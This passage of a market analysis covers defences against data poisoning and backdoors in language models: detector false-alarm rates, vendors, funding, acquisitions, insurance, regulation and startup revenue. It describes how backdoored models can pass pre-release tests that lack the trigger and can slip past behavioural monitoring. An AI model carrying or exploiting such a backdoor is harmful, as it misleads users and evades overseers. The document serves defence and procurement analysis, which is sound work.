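A company that scans only 200 models a year would get about two false alarms, which it could handle without a second automatic check. It could also restrict the scanner to models from unknown publishers. If one in 100 of those models were poisoned, almost half of the alarms would be real.

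Prompt filters have the same problem on a larger scale. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for models that write by filling in hidden words. Its developers set it to flag 5% of clean prompts, and on unpoisoned models it flagged 5.2% to 7.6%. At those rates, a service with 100,000 clean prompts a day would flag 5,200 to 7,600 of them, too many for people to review.

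### Claims that should prompt questions

None of the claims below is necessarily false, but each leaves out something the buyer needs to know.

| Claim | What to ask |
|---|---|
| "Detects poisoning", from a product that filters prompts | Can it identify a poisoned model before anyone sends the trigger? |
| "Scans models for threats" | Does it look for malicious code in the files, for behaviour learned in the weights, or both? |
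| "99% accurate" | How many test models were poisoned? If one in 10,000 is, a product that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. |
| "Perfect AUC score" | What are the miss and false alarm rates at the threshold we would use? AUC measures only how well a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones. |
| "No false positives" | On how many clean models, and did they come from more than one training recipe? |
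| "Needs no knowledge of the trigger" | Was the trigger on a list that the product searched? Does the product need to know the payload? |
| "Tested on a leading benchmark" | Which attacks and tasks, and did the vendor use the same models to tune the product? |
| "Works with any model" | Which model families and sizes has the vendor tested, and does the product need the weights or a clean original? |
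| "Removes backdoors" | How often did the trigger work before and after, and what abilities did the model lose? |
| "Stops unknown attacks" | Who designed the attacks, and did they know how the product works? |

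## Who sells these defences: startups, funding and acquisitions

Hundreds of companies sell security for AI, but few offer to check whether someone has poisoned a model, and hardly any offer to check training data for poison. Most sell filters for the text going into and out of a model, or tools that control what agents can do. These products can reduce the harm a poisoned model does, but they usually can't detect that it is poisoned.

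### How many companies claim to protect models

Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025) listed 457 vendors on 14 October 2026. Prompt Security belongs to a larger security company, SentinelOne, and sells AI security itself, so it competes with many of the companies it lists.

The map sorts vendors into 14 categories based on their public descriptions of their products, according to Prompt Security's *About this Map & Methodology*. A listing therefore shows what a vendor claims to offer, not that the product works. Vendors can appear in more than one category, and on average they appear in 2.7. The map includes startups bought by larger companies but leaves out any that haven't yet described a product publicly.

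Only one category, Model Security, mentions backdoors or poisoning in its description, and 57 vendors, or one in eight, have that label. No category covers checking training data for poison, though a vendor could offer such checks under another label. AI Data Governance, with 76 vendors, concerns the data that agents can read and reveal. Another 74 vendors look for mistakes in how a company has set up its models, datasets and agents. They might notice a storage folder that outsiders can write to, but probably not a poisoned document already inside it.

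Even 57 overstates the number of companies that look for poisoned models. The Model Security category also includes protecting a running model against hostile inputs, so a vendor can qualify without scanning models before they run. The first eight entries in alphabetical order also include both ActiveFence and Alice, which are the same company under two names following a name change in January 2026.

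Among these seven companies' entries in Prompt Security's directory, only Adversa AI's mentions poisoning, as one of the attacks the company's testing covers. According to its entry, AptaSentry blocks compromised models before deployment, but the entry doesn't explain how it recognises them. The others mostly test, monitor or filter AI systems. None of the entries describes a search for an unknown trigger in a model's weights. The sample is small and happens to leave out HiddenLayer and Protect AI, which are known for scanning models, but it still suggests that well under 57 companies sell real backdoor detection.

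The map grew from 294 vendors in June 2026 to 457 in October, and a slightly later count by Prompt Security reached 466. About a third of these vendors are older security companies that have moved into AI, some without changing their name.

### What the products inspect

The table groups the products by what they inspect. The vendor counts come from the October map, and they overlap because many companies sell more than one kind of product.

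| What the product inspects | Vendors in the closest category | Examples | Use against a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files and weights | 57 | HiddenLayer, Protect AI | Can find malware and perhaps some backdoors before anyone uses the model |
| Training data | No category | None in the map's own categories | Could keep poison out of the model |
| Behaviour before release | 94 | Dreadnode, Gray Swan's Shade | Finds a backdoor only if a test happens to set it off |
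| Prompts and outputs in use | 233 | Fiddler's Centor, Gray Swan's Cygnal | May block a payload that looks harmful |
| Agent identity and permissions | 118 | Aembit, Astrix | Limits what a triggered agent can reach |

**Model files and weights.** HiddenLayer, which found the fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face, checks models and their software dependencies for tampering before deployment, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). It also attacks models to find weaknesses and monitors running systems for prompt injection and attempts to steal a model. "Tampering" could mean malware, altered files or a backdoor in the weights, so a buyer should ask which of these the company's scanner looks for.

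Attestable, a startup with $20 million in seed funding (a startup's first large investment), makes software that generates a mathematical proof of which model and input produced each output. This would reveal whether someone had secretly replaced an approved model with a poisoned one. Like a signature, the proof wouldn't help if the approved model was already poisoned.

**Training data.** When vendors do mention data, they are usually worried about leaks. Fiddler's software looks for leaks of training data, and AliasPath replaces sensitive details with stand-ins before a model sees them. Neither checks for poison, and a document that teaches a model to run an attacker's command may contain no private information. A developer that wants to find such documents will mostly have to build its own filters or adapt ones that researchers have published.

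Dreadnode and Gray Swan test how AI systems behave before release. Dreadnode simulates attacks on AI agents using more than 100 techniques, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026). It also examines the MCP servers that connect agents to tools and data, and ranks the problems it finds by severity. Gray Swan sells an automated testing product called Shade and runs Arena, a network of people who try to break AI systems, according to Pulse 2.0's *Gray Swan Raises $40 Million Series A To Scale AI Security Platform*.

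A backdoored model could pass all such tests if none of them contains the trigger, and this is true even of the more than a million attack prompts that AptaSentry advertises. The tests are more useful for showing what an agent could do if it turned hostile, since a tester can see which files and systems it reaches.

Fiddler and Gray Swan sell defences for models in use. Fiddler's Centor models block malicious prompts and harmful outputs, and Fiddler claims they add less than 80 milliseconds to each request. Developers can also use Fiddler's software to trace which step caused an agent to go wrong. Gray Swan's Cygnal enforces rules that customers set for their models and agents.

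A filter like this might stop a backdoored chatbot from sending insults, or an agent from running an obviously malicious command. Like other limits on a model in use, it is unlikely to catch subtly flawed code or biased advice. The guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tested missed most of the poisoned agent data, though those models were freely available and commercial filters may do better. The accounts cited here include no published results from these vendors on agents with hidden backdoors, so a buyer would have to run that test.

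**Agent identity and permissions.** Aembit gives agents short-lived credentials instead of permanent passwords. Before granting an agent access to a tool, it checks the identities of both the agent and the person running it. Astrix lists a company's agents and their login keys, and flags any with more access than they need. A company can use either product to limit agents' credentials and permissions, which reduces the harm a poisoned agent can do, but neither product can detect whether an agent is misusing access it legitimately has.

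Some vendors try to close that gap by learning an agent's normal behaviour. ARMO records an agent's tools, network connections and use of data for 7 to 14 days, then restricts the agent to what it needs. A backdoor that first activates a month later would stand out if it contacted a new server. But if it activated during the observation period, ARMO could include the attacker's server in the permitted connections unless someone reviewed them.

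AariaSec, a much younger company, also looks for agents that stop behaving as usual. In October it had three small customers signed up for trials and no revenue. It publishes a benchmark that includes the kinds of attack its own detector handles worst, and this is more useful to a buyer than a single accuracy figure.

### Funding figures and what they include

Reports of funding for "AI security" usually combine products that defend AI with products that use AI to defend ordinary computers. Tenex, which raised $250 million in March 2026 at a valuation above $1 billion, belongs to the second group. Bloomberg Government's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026) describes it as one of the companies that use AI to fight cyberattacks, and nothing in the report suggests that any of the money will go towards detecting poisoning.

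The next table gives three broader figures that readers could easily confuse.

| Figure | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $14.5 billion raised | All disclosed funding up to 14 October 2026 | 322 vendors on Prompt Security's map, including older security companies |
| $414 million raised | January 2024 to December 2025 | Security for AI and language models, within a sample of 175 startups |
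| $2.83 billion spent | Forecast for 2026 | What companies will pay for AI security tools |

The $414 million comes from Software Strategies Blog, which used data from Crunchbase, a database of startup funding. Its sample was startups that had raised Series A, B or C rounds, the larger investments that normally follow seed funding. The $14.5 billion is 35 times as large, mainly because it covers more companies and counts everything they have ever raised, including money raised before they sold anything for AI.

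The larger total also rose from $7.5 billion in June to $14.5 billion in October, while the number of vendors with funding data grew from 214 to 322. Much of that increase probably comes from adding companies that had already raised their money. The total also seems to count one company twice, since ActiveFence and Alice have separate entries with the same $140 million.

Neither total shows how much investors have put into defending models, because Prompt Security's charts divide each vendor's funding equally among its categories. Applying this method to the October entries would assign about $82 million to Model Security from ActiveFence and Alice alone, even though the company is best known for content moderation and testing. A company that spends nearly all its money on filtering prompts could also appear to be investing heavily in model protection.

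The research firm Gartner expects spending on AI security to rise 83% in 2026 and reach almost $4.78 billion in 2027, according to CFi.CN's *AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese financial news article. The forecast counts customers' spending rather than investors' funding, and it covers AI security tools in general, so it can't serve as an estimate of demand for backdoor scanners.

Individual funding rounds show more clearly what investors want. In September 2026 HiddenLayer raised $100 million from investors including Microsoft's venture fund and Morgan Stanley. The company plans to spend the money on monitoring agents as they work, protecting coding agents and expanding its sales (HiddenLayer, 2026). It mentions in its announcement that models can be poisoned, but doesn't list better detection of poisoned weights among its priorities.

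HiddenLayer reports that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, grew more than tenfold in a year, and that it signed more than 50 new customers for its platform. CFi.CN puts the revenue in the tens of millions of dollars and attributes over 90% of the growth to new customers. These figures don't show how many customers bought the platform for its model scanner and how many bought it to protect their agents.

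Other large rounds also went to companies that deal with agents or access:

- Zenity raised $125 million for agent security in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026).
- Cyera, whose main business is protecting company data, raised another $400 million in September, as reported by Deutscher (2026), in *Cyera raises $400M more amid AI agent security push*.
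- Oak raised $60 million in seed funding in July to prevent unauthorised access to companies' applications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Identity management startup Oak launches with $60M in funding* (2026).

Oak's round is three times the size of Attestable's, and a seed funding total that includes Oak's would be a poor measure of investment in defending models.

### Who has bought whom

Large security companies have bought many of the startups. Prompt Security's map listed 36 acquired companies by 14 October 2026, with 4 deals in 2024, 13 in 2025 and 19 in 2026. The table lists some of the best-known deals and a few that show how buyers' interests have changed. A dash means no price is available.

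| Announced | Company | Buyer | Reported price | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $500 million | Tests models for weaknesses |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million | Scans models and protects AI systems |
| May 2025 | Apex Security | Tenable | About $105 million | Finds and controls AI use in a company |
| August 2025 | Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $250 million | Monitors and filters AI use |
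| September 2025 | Aim Security | Cato Networks | $300–350 million | Filters AI traffic |
| September 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | Tests AI systems and filters their inputs and outputs |
| September 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million | Filters prompts and outputs |
| September 2025 | Pangea | CrowdStrike | $260 million | Detects attacks on AI applications |
| November 2025 | SPLX | Zscaler | – | Tests AI applications |
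| February 2026 | AllTrue.ai | Varonis | About $150 million | Finds AI systems and enforces rules on them |
| March 2026 | Promptfoo | OpenAI | – | Tests AI applications |
| July 2026 | Oasis Security | Cyera | About $1 billion | Controls agents' identities and access |
| August 2026 | Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | – | Checks AI security and compliance |
| October 2026 | Opaque Systems | Anthropic | – | Protects data while AI systems use it |
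| November 2026 | Fiddler | CrowdStrike | About $396 million | Tests, monitors and filters agents |
| November 2026 | Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | About $99 million | Runs simulated attacks on agents |

The prices from Robust Intelligence to Pangea come from *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* by the research firm Forrester, and several are approximate. Paladin Capital Group, a CalypsoAI investor, confirms the $180 million figure in *Paladin led the Series A and follow-on financings for CalypsoAI*. The separate figures for Fiddler and Dreadnode are also estimates. The Wall Street Journal reported a combined price of $495 million, and Deutscher writes that Fiddler probably accounts for about four-fifths of it.

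The acquisitions of Robust Intelligence and Protect AI are the clearest examples of buyers paying for checks on the model itself. Together they account for about $1.15 billion of the roughly $2.6 billion in Forrester's list. Later buyers have mostly chosen filters, testing tools and controls on agents. Cyera's agreement to buy Oasis for around $1 billion was the largest deal in agent security at the time, according to *Cyera buys Oasis Security for $1bn to police AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Oasis manages the accounts and credentials that agents use to reach company data, so its product can limit what data a poisoned agent reaches but doesn't inspect the model.

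Forrester thinks the buyers wanted skilled staff and a finished product sooner than they could build one, and feared being the only large security company with nothing to offer for AI. Small vendors faced tight customer budgets and rules that differed between countries, which made selling early attractive. If Forrester is right, a high price doesn't necessarily mean that a product detects attacks well.

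The startups often sold for many times what they had raised. Apex had raised $7 million and sold for about 15 times that amount. Aim had raised $28 million and sold for 11 to 12 times that amount. CalypsoAI had raised more than $40 million and sold for at most 4.5 times what it had raised. These ratios aren't the investors' returns, which depend on how much of each company they owned. The ratios also leave out startups that failed or never found a buyer.

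### What became of the products

Most buyers have added the startups' technology to larger security suites. Cato uses Aim's technology to inspect AI traffic on its customers' networks, and Tenable turned Apex's product into Tenable AI Exposure. Varonis renamed AllTrue's product to Atlas AI Security. SentinelOne bought Prompt Security to monitor AI use within a broader product for detecting attacks, though Prompt Security still publishes its map under its own name.

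CrowdStrike plans to add Dreadnode's technology to Falcon Guardian, which finds a company's agents and checks whether they meet its security rules. Falcon Guardian will then use Dreadnode's findings to recommend improvements. CrowdStrike is also adding a switch that lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and stop it from restarting, though this would come too late for a backdoor that does its damage in a single step. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*, describes the deals as a way for CrowdStrike to watch, test and explain what agents do.

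A suite can be easier to buy and run than several separate products. But a scanner sold as part of a suite can be harder to judge, because the buyer may have to test it within the larger system, and results from before the takeover may no longer apply. Forrester advises customers to ask which features are available now, which will come later and whether they cost extra. A company that relied on a startup's model scanner should also ask whether the new owner still updates it, since the owner can keep listing the scanner long after its developers have moved to other work.

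AI developers have also started buying these startups. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) describes a purchase by Anaconda, which supplies software for building AI. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo gives a model developer control of a tool that customers can use to test models, so a customer comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's might reasonably want a second test from someone else.

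Anthropic's purchase of Opaque is only partly relevant to defending against poisoning. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Opaque's technology lets AI systems work on sensitive data while the computer's hardware protects it. This can help stop an intruder from reading or changing data during a computation, but it can't show that the data was free of poison when it arrived.

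### The specialists that remain independent

HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Noma all appeared to be independent in early December 2026. HiddenLayer's September funding round was an investment rather than a sale. Gray Swan raised $40 million in May in a round led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona, according to Link's *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (2026). Noma Security's *Noma Named a Market Shaper in Gartner® Emerging Market Quadrant* (2026) places the company among startup vendors as of 23 September.

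Noma helps security teams find weaknesses in their AI systems and manage the risks. Its $100 million round in July 2025 brought its total funding to $132 million, according to CTech's *Noma Security raises $100 million to defend against AI agent vulnerabilities*. Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University on how AI systems fail under attack. Both companies could help a customer find or block unsafe behaviour, but neither funding announcement presents the company's product as a way to find unknown backdoors in a model's weights.

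HiddenLayer is therefore the most relevant of the three to someone who has downloaded a model and wants to check it before using it. Its researchers also investigate malicious models and hold 39 patents on detecting attacks and protecting models. The patents and malware discoveries are signs of expertise, but they don't measure how often the scanner would catch a backdoor like those in published tests.

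The specialists' customer lists are also hard to interpret. HiddenLayer supports an unnamed AI developer whose models have more than 700 million weekly users, Gray Swan says every major frontier lab trusts it, and Alice, according to its directory entry, protects seven of the ten largest foundation models. Such customers have the expertise to evaluate a security product, so their business is some evidence of quality. But a developer might hire these companies to test for dangerous answers, filter abusive prompts or monitor agents, and none of the three claims mentions checking the models' training data.

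## What buyers still cannot get, and whether startups can supply it

Prompt filters and agent controls are easy to buy, but some help against poisoning is hard to find at any price. Sometimes nobody knows how to provide it. In other cases a vendor could provide it but has no access to the data or weights, or too few customers would pay for it.

| Need | What a buyer can get now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
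| Assurance about a closed model's training data | The developer's own statements | Access |
| Detection of triggers that are topics | Research methods with no known false positive rate for whole models | Science |
| Vetting of bought datasets and agent traces | Published filters that catch some kinds of poison | Demand, then science |
| Proof that a repair worked | Tests for a known trigger | Science |
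| Insurance | Some cover for companies that build their own models | Science, because nobody can estimate the losses, and weak demand |

### Why products are missing

An outsider can check a closed model's training data only if the developer agrees. A startup could examine the records in private and publish an opinion, as accountants do when they audit a company. But the developer would choose and pay the auditor, and the auditor would have no agreed standard to apply. Banerjee points out that the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but that no equivalent exists for protecting models from tampering.

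Even an auditor with full access couldn't promise that the data was clean. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poison in a large training dataset "may be very difficult". The auditor could still confirm that the developer keeps proper records of its data.

Topic triggers are hard to detect even in open-weight models. Contestants in the Jane Street puzzle had all the weights and still mostly failed on the large models. The Bonn researchers' method can rank suspicious topics but can't tell a buyer whether a model is poisoned. A startup could make such methods faster and easier to run, but a vendor that claims to have solved the problem should have to prove it in a blind trial.

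Checking datasets and agent traces for poisoning looks like the best opening for a startup. The buyer already has the data, most fine-tuning datasets are small enough to check in full, and the buyer can plant harmless test examples to see whether the product finds them.

Published filters have had uneven results, but a vendor could compare the datasets that one supplier sold to several customers and warn all of them about a suspicious pattern, which a single buyer can't do. The customers would first have to agree to share their data with the vendor.

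Few companies sell this kind of check. Zeltser and Sounil Yu maintain a catalogue of 239 AI security products. Zeltser writes that data security firms such as BigID and Cyera already cover training data, because it is still data. Controlling who can read or change a dataset helps against an intruder, but it doesn't show whether the supplier poisoned the dataset before selling it.

Only nine products in Zeltser's catalogue help a customer respond to an attack on an AI system, and only two help with recovery. Zeltser and Yu searched for more, but mostly found announcements, planned features and general recovery tools with an AI label. Zeltser says this is because response and recovery depend more on people than on technology.

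If that is right, a startup might do better selling investigations than software. Its specialists could test a repair against a known trigger, but they couldn't honestly certify that the model has no other backdoor.

### Insurance

In October 2024 the insurer AXA XL (2024) began offering an addition to its cyber policies that explicitly covers data poisoning. It is for businesses that develop their own generative models, and it applies even if the poisoned training data wasn't the customer's own. Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks* reports that the cover excludes risks from popular chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, so a company that only rents a model gains little from it.

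The law firm Reed Smith says insurers have traditionally excluded the risks of developing these models from cyber policies because they considered those risks new and potentially catastrophic. Poisoning poses another problem for insurers because one backdoor in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Banerjee imagines a poisoned coding agent that writes flawed software for banks, government agencies and defence contractors for nine months before anyone notices.

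Other insurers are now excluding AI from their policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion in 2026 for general liability losses arising from generative AI, according to Jones Day (2026), another law firm. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers haven't checked theirs.

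Many insurance policies don't mention AI. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that RAND researchers read insurers' regulatory filings and concluded that most of the market has taken no position on AI losses. A customer with such a policy may find out whether it covers AI losses only after making a claim.

Buyers may not even know which insurance policy to claim on. In September 2026 AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss that would involve different policies: deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. Poisoning isn't on the list, though a poisoned agent could cause a breach or a defective output. Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the two companies didn't say which part of a customer's insurance would pay in each case.

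Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but they have almost no poisoning losses to work from. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that across 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits, the early losses come mainly from deepfakes and copyright. Companies that merely use AI hardly appear in the data. A customer would also struggle to prove that poisoning caused a particular loss.

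*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to strengthen the market for AI insurance. A stronger market could also help companies that sell model scanning, because insurers might charge less to customers that check their models. Insurers would first need evidence that those checks reduce losses.

### Who can act and who pays

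The organisation best placed to prevent poisoning often isn't the one that suffers from it.

| Buyer | What it can do about poisoning | What it is likely to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Vet the training data, keep records, retrain | Its own staff and computing power, and some outside testing |
| Company that fine-tunes | Choose the original model, scan its weights, vet its own dataset | Scanners and data filters |
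| Company that only rents a model | Limit what agents can do, test outputs, negotiate the contract | Prompt filters, access controls and perhaps insurance |
| Government | Protect its own systems and set rules for suppliers | Research, testing and secure purchasing |

A developer pays the full cost of vetting its data, while its customers bear much of the harm if poisoned data gets through. Unless customers leave or a court makes the developer pay for that harm, it has a financial reason to vet its data less than its customers would want. It also has the data, computing power and specialists to build its own tools, so a startup is more likely to win work as an outside tester than as a supplier of data filters.

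Companies that fine-tune open-weight models are the natural customers for a weight scanner, because they have the files and can reject a model that looks suspicious. But they can avoid much of the risk for free by downloading models only from the original developers.

A company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot scan it. The company could ask for a contract that makes the developer pay for harm from a backdoor, but only a very large customer is likely to get one. Other customers' practical option is to buy tools that limit what an agent can do, which most vendors already sell.

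Governments can do more than any other buyer because they can pay for research that has no immediate market and then make suppliers use the results. The US government funded such research through TrojAI, and Congress has now started on requirements for suppliers.

### What standards and laws require

Two of the documents that vendors and security teams are likely to cite are purely advisory. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, includes *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* in its list of the ten main risks for language model applications. The entry recommends ten measures, several of which fit the problem well, such as tracking where data came from, vetting data vendors and recording every change to a dataset. Others would do little against a backdoor. For example, watching for odd changes in the training error is unlikely to expose 250 poisoned documents among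 billions of tokens.

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, recommends checking the hashes of downloaded data, filtering it, and designing applications on the assumption that the model can't be trusted. It states that following it is voluntary and gives a company no legal defence.

NIST is also preparing more specific sets of security controls for AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, renamed after an executive order in September 2026, is meant to cover language models, agents and AI developers. By late October, NIST had released only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts rather than writing text.

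MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit organisation MITRE. OWASP's advice cites the ATLAS entry on the poisoning of Tay, and the Japanese version, *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, links to an ATLAS technique called "Backdoor ML Model". Security teams can use the catalogue to describe attacks in common terms and plan tests, but it imposes no requirements.

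*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. It counts tampering with pre-trained components as model poisoning, so a company can't ignore poisoning in a model it builds on. The article doesn't name a method or a detection rate, and a company could use the words "where appropriate" to argue that its system needs no scanner.

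High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, even though it is one of the most dangerous places for a backdoor.

The law firm Cooley says the EU postponed these duties in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. A system on the market before its deadline can stay there unless its design changes significantly, so some older systems may never have to comply.

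Separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, which covers the security of general-purpose models.

In the United States, the strongest legal pressure comes from military purchasing. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days from 18 December 2025 to adopt an AI security policy that covers model tampering and malware in model files. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for software, weights and training data that covers data poisoning, and then to change its purchasing rules so that contractors must follow it.

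Congress set no deadline for changing the purchasing rules, and told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits against any slowdown in AI development. The contractors' duties could therefore be strict or quite light.

| Document | Status | What it means for poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM04:2025 | Advice | Ten recommended measures |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary guidance | Definitions and possible defences |
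| MITRE ATLAS | Reference catalogue | Shared names for attacks |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applying from December 2027 at the earliest | Measures against poisoning in high-risk systems, where appropriate |
| US defence act, section 1512 | Law, binding on the Pentagon | A policy on model tampering, due in June 2026 |
| US defence act, section 1513 | Law, but contractors' duties await new purchasing rules | Requirements for contractors, based on a framework that covers data poisoning |

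None of these documents requires a company to buy a backdoor scanner. They can still create some demand, since a security chief who has to show "measures" against poisoning may find it easiest to buy a product. These buyers may not choose the best scanner, because a weak one satisfies the paperwork as well as a good one.

### What security chiefs are buying

The market research firm ETR (2026) surveyed 517 security leaders and found that 59% planned to increase spending on protecting language models and other generative AI. Asked about the hardest data protection problem, 36% named stopping sensitive data from entering prompts, the most common answer. Because that problem concerns what employees give to a model, a prompt filter can address it but a weight scanner can't.

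The consultancy BCG and the research company GLG surveyed 302 security chiefs in March 2026. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) reports which of ten AI security measures 70 of them had adopted. The most common was formal AI governance, at 41%, while 23% monitored or logged their agents and at most one in ten had insurance for agents. The list did not include checking models or training data, so low demand for such checks may partly reflect what people think to ask about.

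In a study of 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach, more than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised software around the model and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. The Ponemon Institute conducted the study, and IBM (2026), which sells security products, sponsored and analysed it. Poisoning wasn't among the leading causes, though an organisation is much more likely to notice a stolen password than a backdoor.

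Gartner (2026) divides its $2.8 billion forecast for spending on AI security in 2026 into five parts.

| Segment | 2026 spending |
|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 million |
| Control of employees' AI use | $433 million |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million |
| AI gateways, which manage traffic to models | $251 million |
| Other | $1,368 million |

Weight scanning has no category of its own and would have to come under application security or "other". Gartner also expects that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls and prompt injection. A security chief who believes that forecast would reasonably spend on those problems first. The whole market is also small compared with the $48.5 billion that Gartner expects companies to spend in 2026 on using AI to defend their other systems (cited in Software Strategies Blog, 2026).

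### The case for independent startups

More companies now have a reason to check other people's models. BCG notes that powerful open models are increasingly available, and companies that download one from an unfamiliar publisher take on a risk that customers of large AI providers mostly avoid. The Pentagon also has a reason, because Congress told it to assess the risks of its AI software, including models from companies in "foreign countries of concern".

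An independent company can also offer an opinion that a model developer can't credibly give about its own product. A cloud provider that makes money from hosting the model has a similar conflict of interest. A startup is less independent if the developer pays for the audit, but a buyer or an insurer could pay instead.

Finally, finding a backdoor takes skills that most security teams don't have. Someone has to choose suitable clean models for comparison, tell a planted trigger from a natural weakness, and keep up with new attacks. Few companies face this problem often enough to justify hiring such a person, but a specialist firm could spread the cost over many customers. BCG finds that startups win customers where large security companies have gaps, and weight scanning is one of those gaps.

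### The case against

The lack of confirmed losses hurts a startup more than a large security company, because the startup may have nothing else to sell. A security chief asking for money to protect passwords can point to actual thefts, but would mostly have laboratory experiments to show when asking for money to defend against backdoors learned in training. One well-documented attack could change that quickly, but a startup can't count on one when planning its finances.

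Customers also find it hard to tell whether a scanner works. If they can't tell, they won't pay extra for a good one, which puts the company that spends the most on research at a disadvantage. BCG warns that many security vendors overpromise on AI. Public blind tests like those NIST ran for TrojAI would help the better startups, but somebody would have to pay for them.

Much of the competition is free. Anyone can use file scanners such as ModelScan and PickleScan, and researchers have published their methods for scanning weights in enough detail for a capable team to rebuild them. A startup can still charge for speed, support and few false alarms, as companies do with other open-source software. But the large AI developers, which have the most at stake, are also the most able to do without that help.

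Bundling may be the biggest commercial threat to startups. Forrester tells security chiefs that model scanning, prompt filtering and agent controls will arrive inside products they already use. Many would welcome that. In ETR's surveys, the share of organisations expecting to add security vendors fell from 51% in 2024 to 35% in 2026.

BCG also asked security chiefs which providers' AI tools they use. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic led with 64%, followed by large security companies (63%), cloud providers (39%) and startups (29%). These figures mostly cover AI tools for general security work, so they don't measure which providers buyers would choose for backdoor scanners. They show that a startup would be competing with companies that already have a contract with the customer.

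A bundled scanner may be worse than a specialist's, and a security company with hundreds of products has little reason to improve a feature that few customers use. But a customer who can't measure the difference will probably accept the free one.

### How much a weight-scanning company could earn

The likely revenue of a company that sells only weight scanning is

$$
R = N \times s \times m \times p
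$$

*N* is the number of organisations that download open-weight models and have a serious security budget, *s* is the share of them that would pay for a separate weight scanner, *m* is the company's share of those customers, and *p* is the yearly price. Nobody publishes reliable figures for these, so the numbers below are assumptions.

Suppose 20,000 organisations qualify and 2% of them would pay, which makes 400 potential customers. If the company wins a quarter of them at $50,000 a year each, its 100 customers bring in $5 million in annual revenue. That would pay for 20 specialists at $250,000 a year each, with nothing left for sales or computing.

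The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Middle value | Plausible range | Revenue over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that qualify | 20,000 | 10,000–40,000 | $2.5–10 million |
| Share that would pay for a separate scanner | 2% | 0.5–20% | $1.25–50 million |
| Company's share of those customers | 25% | 10–40% | $2–8 million |
| Yearly price | $50,000 | $25,000–150,000 | $2.5–15 million |

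Because the formula multiplies the four numbers, doubling any one of them doubles the revenue. The share of organisations that would pay matters most because it is by far the least certain. It could stay below 1% if security suites include a scanner at no extra charge, or rise to 20% after a costly and well-documented attack.

With the middle values, all weight-scanning companies together would earn $20 million, or 0.7% of Gartner's forecast for AI security in 2026. Even if 20% of the organisations paid, the total would be $200 million, about 7% of the forecast. HiddenLayer reportedly earns more than $20 million, but not from scanning alone.

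A legal requirement could raise demand as much as an attack. If the Pentagon made 2,000 contractors scan the models they use, and the company signed a quarter of them at the same price of $50,000 a year, those contracts would bring in $25 million a year, five times the middle estimate. Until there is such an attack or requirement, a startup that wants to build a good weight scanner will probably have to fund it by selling something else, such as dataset checks, investigations or agent security.
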